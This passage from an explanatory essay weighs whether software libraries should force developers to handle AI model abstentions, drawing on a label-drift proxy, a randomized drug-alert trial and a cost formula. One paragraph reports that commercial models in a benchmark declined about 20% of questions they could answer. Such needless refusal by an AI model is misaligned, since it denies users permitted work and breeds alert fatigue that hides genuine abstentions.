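Cummaudo and colleagues collected labels for 6,680 images every eight days for about four months and found changes for 331 images (5%). On those images, the proxy detected 1,334 added labels, 1,127 dropped labels and 1,054 changes in confidence. Many of these changes may not matter, because the limit for confidence was only 0.01. In one example, the proxy returned an error for a photo of a sheep because the service's confidence in "sheep" had risen from 0.962 to 0.982. No developers had tried the system yet. The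 Applied Artificial Intelligence Institute, where the team works, says it also built a tool that helps developers choose their confidence thresholds.

For the desk, the test set could be 100 old tickets, 10 of them without transcripts. The guard would send all 100 to the model before each nightly run, and would stop the run or alert someone if the model invented a sentiment for more than one of the 10. This would add 10% to the number of model calls, and someone would have to keep the tickets up to date. An integrator could also defeat the guard, as with automatic acknowledgement, by writing a program that requests a new token whenever the old one fails.

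### A randomized trial of compulsion

No one seems to have run a randomized trial of compulsory error handling in software, but Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania ran a similar trial in medicine. They tested an alert for doctors who ordered both warfarin, a blood thinner, and a common antibiotic that raises warfarin patients' risk of bleeding. The alert, which Penn Medicine describes as a "nearly hard stop", blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

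The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the new alert or to the hospitals' usual procedure, which relied on pharmacists. Over six months there were 342 alerts. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within 10 minutes.

| Group | Alerts | Did not reorder | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly hard stop | 194 | 111 (57.2%) | 83 (42.8%) |
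| Usual procedure | 148 | 20 (13.5%) | 128 (86.5%) |

The alert roughly halved the share of orders that went ahead. But the university's review board ended the trial early because four patients in the alert group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None came to harm. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the alert would so obviously work that it would be unethical to leave the other patients without it.

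Four delays among 194 alerts is about 2%. Some of the 83 reorders were probably right, because certain patients need both drugs. The trial measured what clinicians ordered, so it can't show whether fewer patients bled. Evidence on prescribing alerts is also generally weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that only 2 of 13 randomized trials had concealed which group the next participant would join.

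A doctor decides about one patient at a time and can look at the chart, while an integrator decides once, in advance, for every future ticket. A thoughtless `except` block therefore affects 50 tickets a night until someone finds it, whereas a doctor's thoughtless override affects one order. A good handler helps just as many tickets as a bad one harms.

### What compulsion costs

An uncaught `AbstentionError` ends the desk's run early, and in a more critical program it could cause an outage like Cloudflare's. A provider can reduce this risk with a function, say `classify_all`, that processes the whole list and returns the answers and the abstentions separately. The integrator would still have to handle the abstentions, but one empty ticket would no longer stop the other 999 from being processed.

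Adding a reason to the list also makes every exhaustive match over it fail its type check after an upgrade. When Anthropic added a stop reason for a full context window, it required integrators using models before Claude 4.5 to add a header to the request to receive it. An old program therefore won't encounter the new value unless its owner switches to a newer model or adds the header. However, integrators who don't know about the header miss a useful signal.

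Forcing people to respond to abstentions also loses its effect if they see too many. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, notes that clinicians ignore many warnings, especially those that seem inconsequential. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) points out that too many alerts can lead doctors to override important ones along with the rest.

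The desk could easily have this problem. In EviBench, good commercial models declined about 20% of the questions they could have answered. At that rate, the desk would get 190 needless abstentions from its 950 transcribed tickets, in addition to the 50 genuine abstentions. About four in five abstentions would then be false alarms. An integrator who looked at ten of them and found eight ordinary tickets might well decide to save all 240 as neutral.

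### When compulsion pays

A rough calculation can help a team decide whether compulsion is worth these costs. The inputs are:

- p, the share of calls on which the model abstains
- u and s, the shares of abstentions that the program silently ignores without and with compulsion
- k, the share of abstentions that stop the program only because of compulsion
- L and C, the losses from one silent error and from one stop
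- H, the cost of writing and running the handling code, per call

Without compulsion, the expected loss per call is puL. With compulsion it is psL + pkC + H. Compulsion therefore pays when

p[(u − s)L − kC] > H.

No one has measured u, s or k for programs that call models, so the figures below are illustrative. They assume that p is 5%, as at the desk, and that compulsion cuts the share of ignored abstentions from 80% to 40%, a halving like the one in Strom's trial. They also assume that k is 0.1%, which with 18,250 abstentions a year means about 18 stops, or one every three weeks.

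| Use | L | C | H | p[(u − s)L − kC] | Does compulsion pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment chart | $0.50 | $50 | $0.003 | $0.0075 | Yes |
| Automatic refunds | $20 | $50 | $0.003 | $0.40 | Yes |
| Live call routing | $0.50 | $5,000 | $0.003 | −$0.24 | No |
| Trial script, 200 tickets | $0.50 | $1 | $0.25 | $0.01 | No |

For the chart, the calculation is 0.05 × (0.4 × $0.50 − 0.001 × $50) = $0.0075 per call. The handling code costs $1,095 a year, which is $0.003 for each of the desk's 365,000 calls. The desk's net gain is $0.0045 per call, or $4.50 a night. For the trial script, even $50 of work is too much, because it covers only 200 calls.

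The result for the chart is easily reversed. Forcing callers to handle abstentions is no longer worthwhile if the run breaks down more than about once a week (k above 0.28%), if the model abstains on fewer than 2% of tickets, or if integrators get so used to dismissing abstentions that s rises above 58%.

Needless abstentions can also reverse the result. Suppose the model abstains on 240 tickets (p = 24%), and the desk pays a person $0.50 to classify each of the 190 that have usable transcripts. The left side rises to $0.036 per call, but the reviews add $0.095 to H. A better prompt or model would help the desk more than a stricter SDK. For refunds, where a silent error costs $20, forcing callers to handle abstentions would still easily be worth the cost.

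Live call routing fails only because a stop costs so much. With those figures, compulsion would save money only if fewer than about one abstention in 36,000 stopped the program. The team could instead use something like the warning mode that Cummaudo and colleagues describe, in which the program sends the caller to the general queue and alerts an engineer. The program doesn't stop, so k is zero. People ignore warnings more readily than errors, but even if s were 60% instead of 40%, the left side would be 0.05 × 0.2 × $0.50 = $0.005, still more than the $0.003 that handling costs.
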